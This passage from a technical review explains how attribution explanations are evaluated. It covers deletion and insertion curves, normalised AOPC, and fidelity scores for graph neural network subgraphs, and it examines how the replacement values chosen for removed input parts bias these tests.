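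The ranking A, B, C, D scores better on deletion, and A, C, B, D scores better on insertion, because A and B are redundant. Removing A has no effect while B is still there, so a good deletion order removes them close together. Adding B has no effect once A is present, so a good insertion order adds C next.

A third ranking, C, A, B, D, has the lowest deletion area of all, 0.45, but its insertion area of 0.675 is below the maximum of 0.725. No ranking is best in both tests. No ranking is best at every step of deletion either, because C is the most damaging single part to remove but A and B are the most damaging pair, and a ranking that starts with C cannot have A and B as its top two.

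This conflict cannot arise if each part contributes separately to the score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, the rankings that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion.

Redundancy can also hide shortcuts. If A is a horse and B is a copyright tag, the rankings A, C, B, D and B, C, A, D both have the best possible insertion area, but only the second ranks the tag first. A high insertion score therefore does not rule out a shortcut among the lower-ranked parts.

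### Why raw areas are not comparable across models

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested an older classifier, VGG16. All four attribution methods they compared had lower deletion and insertion areas on VGG16 than on ResNet50. RISE, for example, had a deletion area of 0.098 and an insertion area of 0.666 on VGG16. The explanations of VGG16 were therefore better than those of ResNet50 by the deletion measure but worse by the insertion measure. This may be because ResNet50 gives higher probabilities throughout, which would raise both curves regardless of the quality of the attributions.

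The difficulty remains even if two models start and end at the same scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with small models of four on/off features, all equal to 1. The paper defines comprehensiveness as the average drop in the score over all steps when the most important features are removed first. It defines sufficiency as the same average when the least important features are removed first, so lower sufficiency is better.

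| Model | Lowest possible average drop | Highest possible average drop |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct attributions for the two linear models are known, since each feature contributes exactly its weight. These attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.90 for the other, because the second model relies mostly on one feature. The "or" and "and" models are a more extreme case, since the worst possible ranking for the "and" model has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible ranking for the "or" model (0.60).

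Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each result between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

In the example with parts A to D, the average drop can range from 0.275 to 0.55. The order A, C, B, D has an average drop of 0.475, which gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.73. The order A, B, C, D gets 0.91, and C, A, B, D gets 1. The tests still conflict after normalisation, because A, C, B, D has the best possible normalised sufficiency but not the best normalised comprehensiveness.

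Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. $N$ parts have $N!$ rankings, or about 479 million for a text of 12 words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time. It tries every remaining word at each step and keeps only the $B$ best partial rankings. This takes about $BN^2$ model evaluations. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. Even with a beam of 5, a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

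They applied the correction to twelve language models and five datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A raw score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

To see how much the correction changes the order of the models, Edin and colleagues computed Kendall's rank correlation between the raw and normalised orders, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For models ranked by sufficiency, the correlation was only 0.47 on longer reviews from the same site and 0.43 on sentences from movie reviews. For models ranked by comprehensiveness, it was 0.87 and 0.89 on these two datasets but only 0.25 on news articles. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models, and they conclude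 that those studies' findings may need to be re-examined.

Comparisons of attribution methods on a single model are much safer, with corresponding correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. For a single input, normalisation cannot change which of two methods does better, because it applies the same increasing function to both scores. The order can change only when scores are averaged across inputs, because normalisation gives some inputs more weight.

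*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a correction that takes less computation, for models that reason about images and text. It rescales each curve so that the full input scores 1 and the fully altered input scores 0, which removes differences in confidence without any search. But the curves for all four small models in the table already run from 1 to 0, so this correction would not make their scores any more comparable.

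### Methods that optimise the curves

A search for the best possible ranking can also be used as an attribution method. Several recent methods either run a new search for each image or train a second network to predict good rankings.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, improve on greedy search, which divides an image into regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Greedy search can miss regions that help only in combination, like the cues of an AND function. Their method, TRACE, samples sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the sets with the highest scores, and samples more often from the regions that recur in them. Greedy search then completes the ranking. For one version of the image model CLIP, TRACE raised the area under the insertion curve on correctly classified photographs from 0.843 to 0.868.

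On a different version of CLIP, the insertion area improved from 0.668 to 0.685, but the deletion area worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. The search in these experiments selected regions only by how well they preserved the score, and redundant regions add little by that measure. The four-part example shows how such a search can improve insertion while worsening deletion.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce heatmaps for a fixed classifier by minimising the deletion area minus the insertion area. Gradients cannot pass through the step that sorts pixels into a ranking, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation that lets a pixel belong partly to several ranks. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a single pass through the network gave a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. Three further optimisation steps on each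 test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649. The strongest competitor, TIS, had 0.142 and 0.638 and took about twice as long as the version with extra steps.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) also train a network, called Ra-NEM. They report the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers, and RISE averaged 0.422. Ra-NEM took about 4 milliseconds, and RISE took almost 13 seconds. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher.

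During training, Ra-NEM always keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others with blur, zeros or noise. Møller and colleagues argue that this also optimises deletion, because either area can be computed from the other. But their equation for deletion assumes that the least important pixels are removed first. If the most important are removed first, as in the RISE test, one area can no longer be computed from the other. In the four-part example, the orderings A, C, B, D and A, C, D, B have the same insertion area of 0.725, but their deletion areas are 0.525 and 0.65.

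Møller and colleagues also show that a single ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of $n$ parts always lies inside the best set of $n+1$ parts. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models, though the method still runs without it. When the condition fails, a single heatmap cannot show the best explanation subset at every size, however well the training works.

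These results show that some rankings score better on the classifiers' responses than those the older methods found. An optimised ranking's high score also helps in judging other attributions, because it shows how much they could have improved. But a high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was optimised for that score. Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion "proxy measures" and warn that optimising individual pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier. They rank larger regions instead, vary the regions' size and position during training, and penalise isolated peaks in the heatmap.

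Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve without restricting the model's internal behaviour. The highest insertion scores in their comparison came from fragmented, noisy heatmaps, and the model could reach the predicted class on the altered images through a different internal computation from the one it used on the original image.

Measures not used in the training are a better check. One such measure in the study by Schinagl and colleagues is how far the classifier's confidence drops when the image is multiplied by its heatmap, which darkens unimportant areas. A smaller drop is better. For the classifier with the results above, the average drop was 12.5% with the refined heatmaps and 11.2% with those of TIS, so the refined heatmaps came second on this measure despite scoring best on deletion and insertion.

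## Fidelity scores for subgraph explanations

Deletion and insertion curves need a ranking of the parts, but many GNN explanation methods, such as SubgraphX, return one subgraph without ranking its edges. Researchers therefore test the subgraph as a whole. Fid+ is the drop in the score when they remove the subgraph, and Fid- is the drop when they keep only the subgraph. These correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, for text.

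### Definitions and an example

Let $G$ be the input graph, $G_S$ the explanation subgraph, and $G_{\bar S}$ the graph without it. Yuan and colleagues give two forms of each measure. In the probability form, the score $s$ is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full graph:

$$\text{Fid}_+ = s(G) - s(G_{\bar S}), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = s(G) - s(G_S)$$

In the accuracy form, Fid+ is 1 if the model predicts a different class for $G_{\bar S}$ than for $G$, and 0 otherwise. Fid- is the same score for $G_S$. Researchers average the results over many graphs, so the accuracy form gives the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. In both forms, a high Fid+ suggests that the subgraph is necessary, and a low Fid- suggests that it is sufficient.

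Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a probability of 0.92 of being mutagenic. Without its nitro group the molecule gets 0.35, and the nitro group alone gets 0.55. Then

$$\text{Fid}_+ = 0.92 - 0.35 = 0.57, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = 0.92 - 0.55 = 0.37.$$

The accuracy form makes the explanation look better. If the model answers "mutagenic" whenever its probability is above 0.5, removing the group changes the answer and keeping only the group does not. Fid+ is therefore 1 and Fid- is 0, the best possible values, even though the probability from the group alone is only slightly above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues describe the probability form as more sensitive. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, consider the accuracy form more suitable for classification. The function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* in PyTorch Geometric, a popular GNN library, follows *GraphFramEx* and would return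 1 and 0 for this molecule.

### Combining the two scores

The simplest combination is the difference Fid+ − Fid-, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, list among the standard measures. For the molecule it is 0.20. Amara and colleagues instead propose the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-:

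$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights of 0.5, the molecule's characterization score is 1 / (0.5/0.57 + 0.5/0.63), or about 0.60. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an explanation needs both properties to score well. A subgraph with a Fid+ of 0.20 and a Fid- of 0 has the same difference between the two, 0.20, but its characterization score is only 0.33.

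The choice between the two can reverse a comparison. Yuan and colleagues tested several methods on artificial graphs containing either a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes. Each explanation left out about 70% of the graph. PGExplainer, one of the methods, trains a network on the whole dataset to predict which edges matter. The last two columns below are calculated from the average Fid+ and Fid-, with equal weights.

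| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid- | Difference | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Random edges | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.47 |

PGExplainer has the lowest Fid- of the methods tested, but a much lower Fid+ than random edges. It ranks ahead of random edges on the difference between the two scores but far behind them on the characterization score. Its subgraphs nearly preserve the prediction, but so does the rest of the graph, which would be expected if the graphs contain redundant cues. Random edges can have a higher Fid+ because removing edges all over a graph can change the prediction without identifying anything in particular that the model relies on.

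Explanations that are sufficient but not necessary seem to be common. Amara and colleagues compared twelve methods for explaining node classifications on ten real datasets, including networks of web pages and scientific papers. Explanations had up to ten edges. Most methods had a Fid- close to 0, but only three had a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings: plain gradients, occlusion, and a baseline that uses a node's distance from the target and ignores the model. The baseline probably did well because a GNN classifies a node from its neighbours' messages, so removing the nearest edges cuts off many of those messages whatever the GNN has learned.

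Gradients had the best characterization score overall on these datasets. But on a graph of eBay transactions, GNNExplainer was the best method for explaining correctly detected fraud, and its explanations were both sufficient and necessary. A ranking of methods on one collection of graphs may therefore not hold for another.

### Same names, different tests

Papers use "fidelity" for opposite tests. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* defines it as the change in the prediction after removing the explanation. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as how close the prediction from the explanation alone is to the original one. High fidelity is therefore evidence that the explanation is necessary for the prediction in the first paper and sufficient for it in the second.

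The plus and minus signs do not always show which test is meant. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses Fid+ for a formula that it describes as testing the important subgraph alone, and Fid- for one that tests the effect of removing it. If these definitions are taken literally, the standard characterization score, which the paper computes from both, is highest for subgraphs that are neither sufficient nor necessary. The same passage also calls Fid+ a removal test, so the swap is probably a mistake, but anyone who copied the definitions would get reversed results.

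Other papers use two terms from causal inference, probability of sufficiency (PS) and probability of necessity (PN), which *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) adopted for GNNs. As the 2023 survey defines them, PN is the accuracy form of Fid+, and PS is 1 minus the accuracy form of Fid-.

Even when the names agree, the tests can differ in three ways:

- **The reference label.** Amara and colleagues compare predictions either with the model's original prediction or with the true label. In the accuracy form, the two versions always agree if there are only two classes. With more classes they can differ. Suppose the true class is A, the model predicts B, and it predicts C once the subgraph is gone. The first version counts a change, but the second does not, because both answers are wrong. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the true label. To find out what a model relies on,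 the model's own prediction is the better reference, since a shortcut may be the cause of a wrong answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) likewise argues that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, which may diverge from human-defined labels.
- **Deleting or zeroing.** Some tests delete edges or nodes, while others keep the structure and set the node features to zero. The SubgraphX paper uses zeros when it computes Shapley values, because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. The carbon atom next to a zeroed nitro group still has the same number of neighbours, and a GNN may use that number. If the tester deletes the group, the carbon atom loses a neighbour.
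- **The size of the explanation.** Larger subgraphs tend to have a higher Fid+, so Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same sparsity, the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Amara and colleagues fix the number of edges instead, because people cannot make sense of an explanation with too many edges, however large the graph is.

### A common template

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that these scores are all versions of one template. The tester chooses a measure $d$ of how much the model's output changes between the original graph $G$ and an altered graph $G'$. The tester also chooses two probability distributions over altered graphs: $p_R$ keeps the explanation and changes the complement, and $p_C$ does the reverse. Then

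$$\text{Suf} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\,[d(G, G')], \qquad \text{Nec} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\,[d(G, G')].$$

A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary one has a high Nec. The common scores differ in the choices they make:

| Scores | Measure of change | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fid-, Fid+ | Difference in the predicted class's probability | Delete all edges and zero all features outside (Fid-) or inside (Fid+) the explanation |
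| Robust Fid-, robust Fid+ | Same | Delete a random subset of the edges outside or inside the explanation |
| PS, PN | Whether the prediction changes | Multiply the parts outside or inside the explanation by their relevance scores |
| Unfaithfulness | Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all classes | Zero all features outside the explanation |

Azzolin and colleagues again take the harmonic mean of the converted values $e^{-\text{Suf}}$ and $1 - e^{-\text{Nec}}$. For the nitro group, these are 0.69 and 0.43, and their mean is 0.53. The characterization score for the same three probabilities was 0.60, so values from different scores are not comparable.

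Their Proposition 1 states that two scores of this kind can disagree by as much as the range of $d$ allows. The proof starts with an explanation that is perfectly sufficient under one distribution of changes. It then constructs a second distribution that always picks whichever graph containing the explanation changes the output the most. For example, the nitro group alone gets 0.55, but the same group attached to some other structure might get 0.02. Testing with only that structure would give a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.37 for Fid-.

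This is a worst case, and the proposition does not establish how often it occurs. But it requires only one graph that contains the explanation and gets a very different output. Azzolin and colleagues also point out that existing scores do test different sets of graphs, with little or no overlap.

The score also depends on $d$. If the probabilities of three classes change from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), Fid- is 0 because the first class keeps its probability, but a measure that compares all three probabilities is above 0.

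To see whether such choices matter, Azzolin and colleagues measured the sufficiency of explanations from LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select a subgraph and then predict from it. The dataset, Motif2, contains artificial graphs in which one of three motifs determines the class. One test replaced the complement with that of another graph and also deleted random edges. The other only deleted edges from the complement. They ran both tests on graphs like those in training and on graphs whose motifs were attached to new structures. The table gives the converted sufficiency as a percentage, so higher is better.

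| Model | Familiar graphs, swap and delete | Familiar graphs, delete only | Unfamiliar graphs, swap and delete | Unfamiliar graphs, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

On familiar graphs, LECI scored highest in the first test and GSAT in the second. On unfamiliar graphs, CIGA scored highest in the first and LECI in the second. But the leaders were only two or three points ahead, and results varied by up to nine points between training runs, so these changes in the lead could be due to chance. On a dataset of coloured digits, the methods ranked in the same order in all four columns.

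CIGA's rise from 65 on familiar graphs to 85 on unfamiliar ones is harder to dismiss, but it may not mean that CIGA's explanations improved. A model that ignored its input would get perfect sufficiency for any explanation, and CIGA classified only 46% of the unfamiliar graphs correctly, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score means little unless its $d$, $p_R$ and $p_C$ are known. For example, a bank that has to certify its explanations of loan decisions could choose the settings that make those explanations look most faithful and not disclose its choice.

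### Irrelevant edges in the explanation

An explanation should include the parts that matter and leave out the rest. According to Proposition 2, Fid+, PN and robust Fid+ cannot detect irrelevant edges in an explanation.

Suppose a GNN with one round of message passing classifies $u_1$ in a line of 100 nodes, $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow \dots \leftarrow u_{100}$. Only the message from $u_2$ can reach $u_1$, so the other 98 edges have no effect on the prediction. The model's score is 0.9 with that message and 0.4 without it. One explanation contains only the edge between $u_1$ and $u_2$, and another contains all 99 edges. Deleting either explanation leaves $u_1$ without messages, so Fid+ is 0.5 for both. Keeping either one preserves the message, so Fid- is 0 for both. The characterization score is therefore 0.67 for both, even though the second explanation includes 98 irrelevant edges.

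Robust Fid+ has the same problem. It deletes each edge of the explanation independently with probability $\kappa$. If $r$ of these edges are relevant, the chance of deleting at least one of them is $1 - (1-\kappa)^r$, no matter how many irrelevant edges the explanation contains.

Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number $b$ of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If the explanation has $n$ edges, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is

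$$1 - \binom{n-r}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b},$$

which falls as irrelevant edges are added (Proposition 3). On the line graph with $b = 1$, the average drop in the score is 0.5 for the one-edge explanation and about 0.005 for the 99-edge one.

The budget $b$ must not grow with the size of the explanation, because the extra deletions would offset the extra edges. It should not depend on the size of the individual graph either. For example, if an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the budget is 10% of the graph's edges, the test deletes one explanation edge in a 10-edge graph and hits the relevant one half the time. In a 20-edge graph, it deletes both explanation edges and always hits the relevant one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base $b$ on the average size of the graphs in the dataset.

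They compared the two approaches on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first with the top 30% of edges and then with the top 90%. Robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21, so the much larger explanation looked a little more necessary, while the fixed-budget score fell from 54 to 34. The budget $b$ was 30% of the average graph, so the test deleted roughly all of a typical small explanation but only a third of a large one. Budgets of 3%, 5% and 10% gave a similar pattern, including for LECI and for a dataset of real molecules.

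A small fixed budget also has a weakness when cues are redundant, as in the graph with five red nodes. If either of two nitro groups is enough for the model to answer "mutagenic", deleting one bond hardly changes the score, so a correct explanation that names both groups looks unnecessary. A larger budget reduces this problem but makes the test less sensitive to irrelevant edges when the explanation is small.

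### Why strict faithfulness can be uninformative

Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary. Proposition 4 shows that for one class of GNNs, strictly faithful explanations contain no information about what the model has learned.

The result concerns injective GNNs, which always give different outputs to inputs with different computation graphs. The computation graph is the part of the input that can reach the prediction. For a GNN with $L$ rounds of message passing, it is everything within $L$ steps of the node being classified, or the whole graph if the GNN classifies whole graphs. Researchers value injectivity because a GNN needs it to distinguish graphs as well as the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart.

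The proof considers two classes and changes that only remove things. If the explanation omits any part of the computation graph, the tester can alter that part and, by injectivity, the output will change, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. If the explanation includes anything outside the computation graph, the tester can alter it without changing the output, so the explanation is not strictly necessary. Only the computation graph is therefore both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary.

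For a GNN that classifies molecules, the strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole molecule. If one injective GNN relied almost entirely on nitro groups and another on carbon rings, both would get the same explanation for any given molecule, and anyone could write that explanation without knowing either model's weights.

This result depends on counting every change in the output, however small. If removing a bond lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.919, the explanation must include that bond. If only changes in the predicted class count, the argument no longer applies and a smaller subgraph can be strictly faithful. Azzolin and colleagues also mention doubts about whether trained GNNs are ever injective.

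GNNs with a built-in subgraph selector can avoid the problem in principle. A small subgraph can be strictly faithful if the selector always picks it when the complement changes and the rest of the model uses only that subgraph. Even then, the choice of subgraph could convey the label to the rest of the model. In practice, popular designs leak information from the complement. For example, many selectors give unimportant edges a low weight instead of removing them, so messages still pass along those edges.

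Azzolin and colleagues tried to close such leaks, with mixed results. One change reduced the influence of low-weight nodes when the model combines all nodes into a prediction. It improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Forcing the weights to be exactly 0 or 1 reduced GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%, probably because such weights are hard to train. Better sufficiency would also help these models generalise to new kinds of graph.

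### Small subgraphs that are faithful enough

Proposition 4 rules out strict faithfulness as a useful goal for injective GNNs, but Fid+ and Fid- measure degrees of faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues note that one can instead look for an explanation that is faithful enough and much smaller than the computation graph. The nitro group is such an explanation. Its Fid- of 0.37 is far from perfect, but removing its three atoms lowers the probability by 0.57. A GNN that relied on carbon rings would give different scores for the same group, so the scores carry some information about the weights.

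Zheng and colleagues build this compromise into their definition. They call a classifier $(s, \zeta)$-explainable if there are explanations, averaging at most $s$ edges, that leave at most $\zeta$ of further information about the predicted label in the rest of the graph. Setting $\zeta$ to zero requires perfect sufficiency, and a larger $\zeta$ allows smaller explanations. Changes to the model can also raise the degree of faithfulness. The linear rule that Azzolin and colleagues added in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* raised it almost tenfold in some settings on a task that combined a motif with a count of node features.

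How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. For high-stakes decisions, Azzolin and colleagues recommend allowing every possible change to the complement, including added nodes and edges, and comparing the probabilities of all classes. If nobody is likely to manipulate the input, they consider it reasonable to test only removals, and to look only at the predicted class if the user cares only about that.

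The score of 0.55 for the nitro group alone may be unreliable. The group has only two bonds, far fewer than the molecules on which the GNN was trained, so its score could be low because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Zheng and colleagues designed robust fidelity to reduce this kind of distribution shift.

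## What to put in place of the removed part

A standard image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a test that removes part of a photograph has to put something in its place. Removal tests use black, blur or a mask token to represent missing content, but the model processes these like any other input. A partly blacked-out photograph can therefore be unfamiliar to a model, just as a nitro group without the rest of its molecule can be.

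### The distribution-shift objection

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

1. Removing part of an input produces an input unlike those in the training data.
2. Training gives a model no reason to behave sensibly on such inputs, so its score there may be erratic.
3. A removal test records only the change in the score, whatever caused it.
4. Therefore a drop in the score may not show that the removed part mattered.

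Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can confirm that images with parts removed are unusual inputs for a model. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied such a detector to normal photographs and to the altered ones from insertion and deletion tests. For ResNet-50, it reached an AUROC of 0.90, which means it had a 90% chance of rating a random altered image as stranger than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

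Zheng and colleagues explain why an accurate classifier can still give probabilities far from the true ones for an explanation subgraph on its own, or for a graph with part of it removed. Accuracy only requires the probabilities to be close to the true ones on typical inputs, which make up nearly all of the data.

The filler can also hide the model's dependence on the removed part. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Setting the pixels of a black cat's fur to zero makes them black, so the evidence stays in the image and may even become stronger. The score does not drop, and the fur wrongly appears unimportant.

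### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed early on how erratically a model can behave when parts of its input are removed. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. When they blacked out a random half of every image, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares.

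They called this effect missingness bias. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so loss of evidence was not the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predicted classes were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

The bias affected both how explanations were made and how they were tested. LIME, for example, needs a filler colour for its altered copies of an image. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They then blacked out the top-ranked regions of four explanations for ResNet-50: its own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a different kind of model, and a random one. Predictions changed at about the same rate for all four, so the removal test did not distinguish ResNet-50's own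 explanation from a random one.

A vision transformer reads an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so a tester can leave patches out without filling the gap. Jain and colleagues found that when they did this, a small vision transformer mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. The removal test then worked as intended, and the model's own LIME explanation did best of the four. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same method. Networks like ResNet-50 can't leave patches out, because they slide filters across a complete grid. For these, Jain and colleagues found that training on partly blacked-out images reduced the bias.

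### How chance gets into an explanation

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that altered inputs are a problem but reject the usual argument for why. They say that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop in the score. Asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

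Hase and colleagues start their own argument from the expectation that an attribution reflects how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, however, the score depends heavily on things the model did not learn from data, such as its prior (the tendencies built in by the designer's choices) and the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

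They illustrate this with a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is its score minus the score the model gives when the mask token replaces it. The mask never occurs in the training data, so the model doesn't learn a score for it. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed, and both give "superb" a score of 0.95 for positive. If the mask gets 0.90 in the first run and 0.30 in the second, the importance of "superb" is 0.05 in the first and 0.65 in the second, even though both models have learned the same thing about the word.

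Hase and colleagues propose making masked inputs familiar to the model. During training they add a second copy of every text, with the same label, in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remain. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The extra training also nearly erased the differences between ways of removing words. Without it, replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

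Explanations often scored worse on the retrained models. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best explanations found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points before the extra training and 31.6 after. Hase and colleagues think the earlier figure was inflated, because strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal sends the score to an extreme. The ranking of methods also changed. On sentence pairs, Anchors, which searches for words that almost always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME on the standard models (11.9 versus 20.0, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency on the retrained ones (31.0 versus 27.1).

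The extra training has to come before the audit because it changes the model. Someone who retrains a finished model in order to explain it learns only about the retrained version, which may rely on different words than the original. Hase and colleagues also concede that the extra training is not guaranteed to remove the influence of the seed and the prior.

### Eleven replacement values compared

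The objection matters much less in practice if the filler has little effect on which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* tests this with 14,000 explanations of ResNet-50 and eleven replacement values. Some add noise, some insert one fixed value such as zero or the mean, some reuse nearby pixels, and some keep part of the image's frequency content.

For deletion, the ranking of attribution methods changed greatly with the filler, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a filler that suited it. The rankings for insertion were much steadier. To see why, the researchers measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very far from the training images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close to them.

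The difference arises because the tests start from different images. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, and most of the area under its curve accumulates before much of the photograph has been removed. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of filler, so it favors heatmaps that return the network to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. Insertion's steadier rankings are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as Møller and colleagues do for Ra-NEM, did not remove the dependence on the filler either.

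Even in a linear model, the ranking of features can depend on how they are removed, so strange inputs explain only part of this dependence. Take $s = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $x_1 = 0.2$, $x_2 = 1$. If removal means setting a feature to zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 0.6 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, so $x_2$ matters more. If removal means adding the same kind of random noise to either feature, $x_1$ matters three times as much. Both rankings are correct, but zeroing measures how much each feature contributes to the score at this input, while adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to changes in each feature.

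The study then scores each filler on how much information it removes and how unfamiliar it makes the image. The fillers that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most fillers, the network still confidently predicted a class when the whole image was filler, so these fillers were not neutral. As an alternative, the researchers optimise an image until the activations feeding the network's last layer are close to zero. This image balanced the two properties better. It looks very different from one network to the next, so what counts as empty depends on the model.

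### Filling the gap with a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues try to keep the altered image realistic. Their test, FUD, uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. FUD works like this:

1. Keep the pixels that the attribution ranks highest and fill the rest with noise.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction that the diffusion model rates as more realistic, then restore the kept pixels exactly.
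3. Repeat until the noise has gone. In the last 5% of the steps, also push the image away from the predicted class.
4. Record the classifier's score, and start again with fewer pixels kept.

A higher score is better, because it means that the kept pixels are enough to preserve the prediction. The push in step 3 is there to stop the diffusion model from painting in new evidence for the class. If $P(x)$ is the probability of an image among real photographs and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the tested classifier gives to the predicted class $y$, the image moves in the direction

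$$\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier supplies the second. The second term can only be added late in the process, because a classifier's gradients are not very informative when the image is still mostly noise.

In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the filled images were harder to detect as unfamiliar. The detection AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for ResNet-50 and from 0.88 to 0.65 for a vision transformer, still above the 0.5 expected by chance. The curves also became smoother. With Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the number of pixels removed and the loss of confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.69. Filling takes about four seconds per image, while blacking out pixels takes almost no time.

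Zhu and colleagues compared eleven attribution methods, and the rankings depended on the test. ISA had the highest insertion score, 0.568, but ranked second to last under FUD. BIG, which ranked first under FUD, had the third-worst deletion score.

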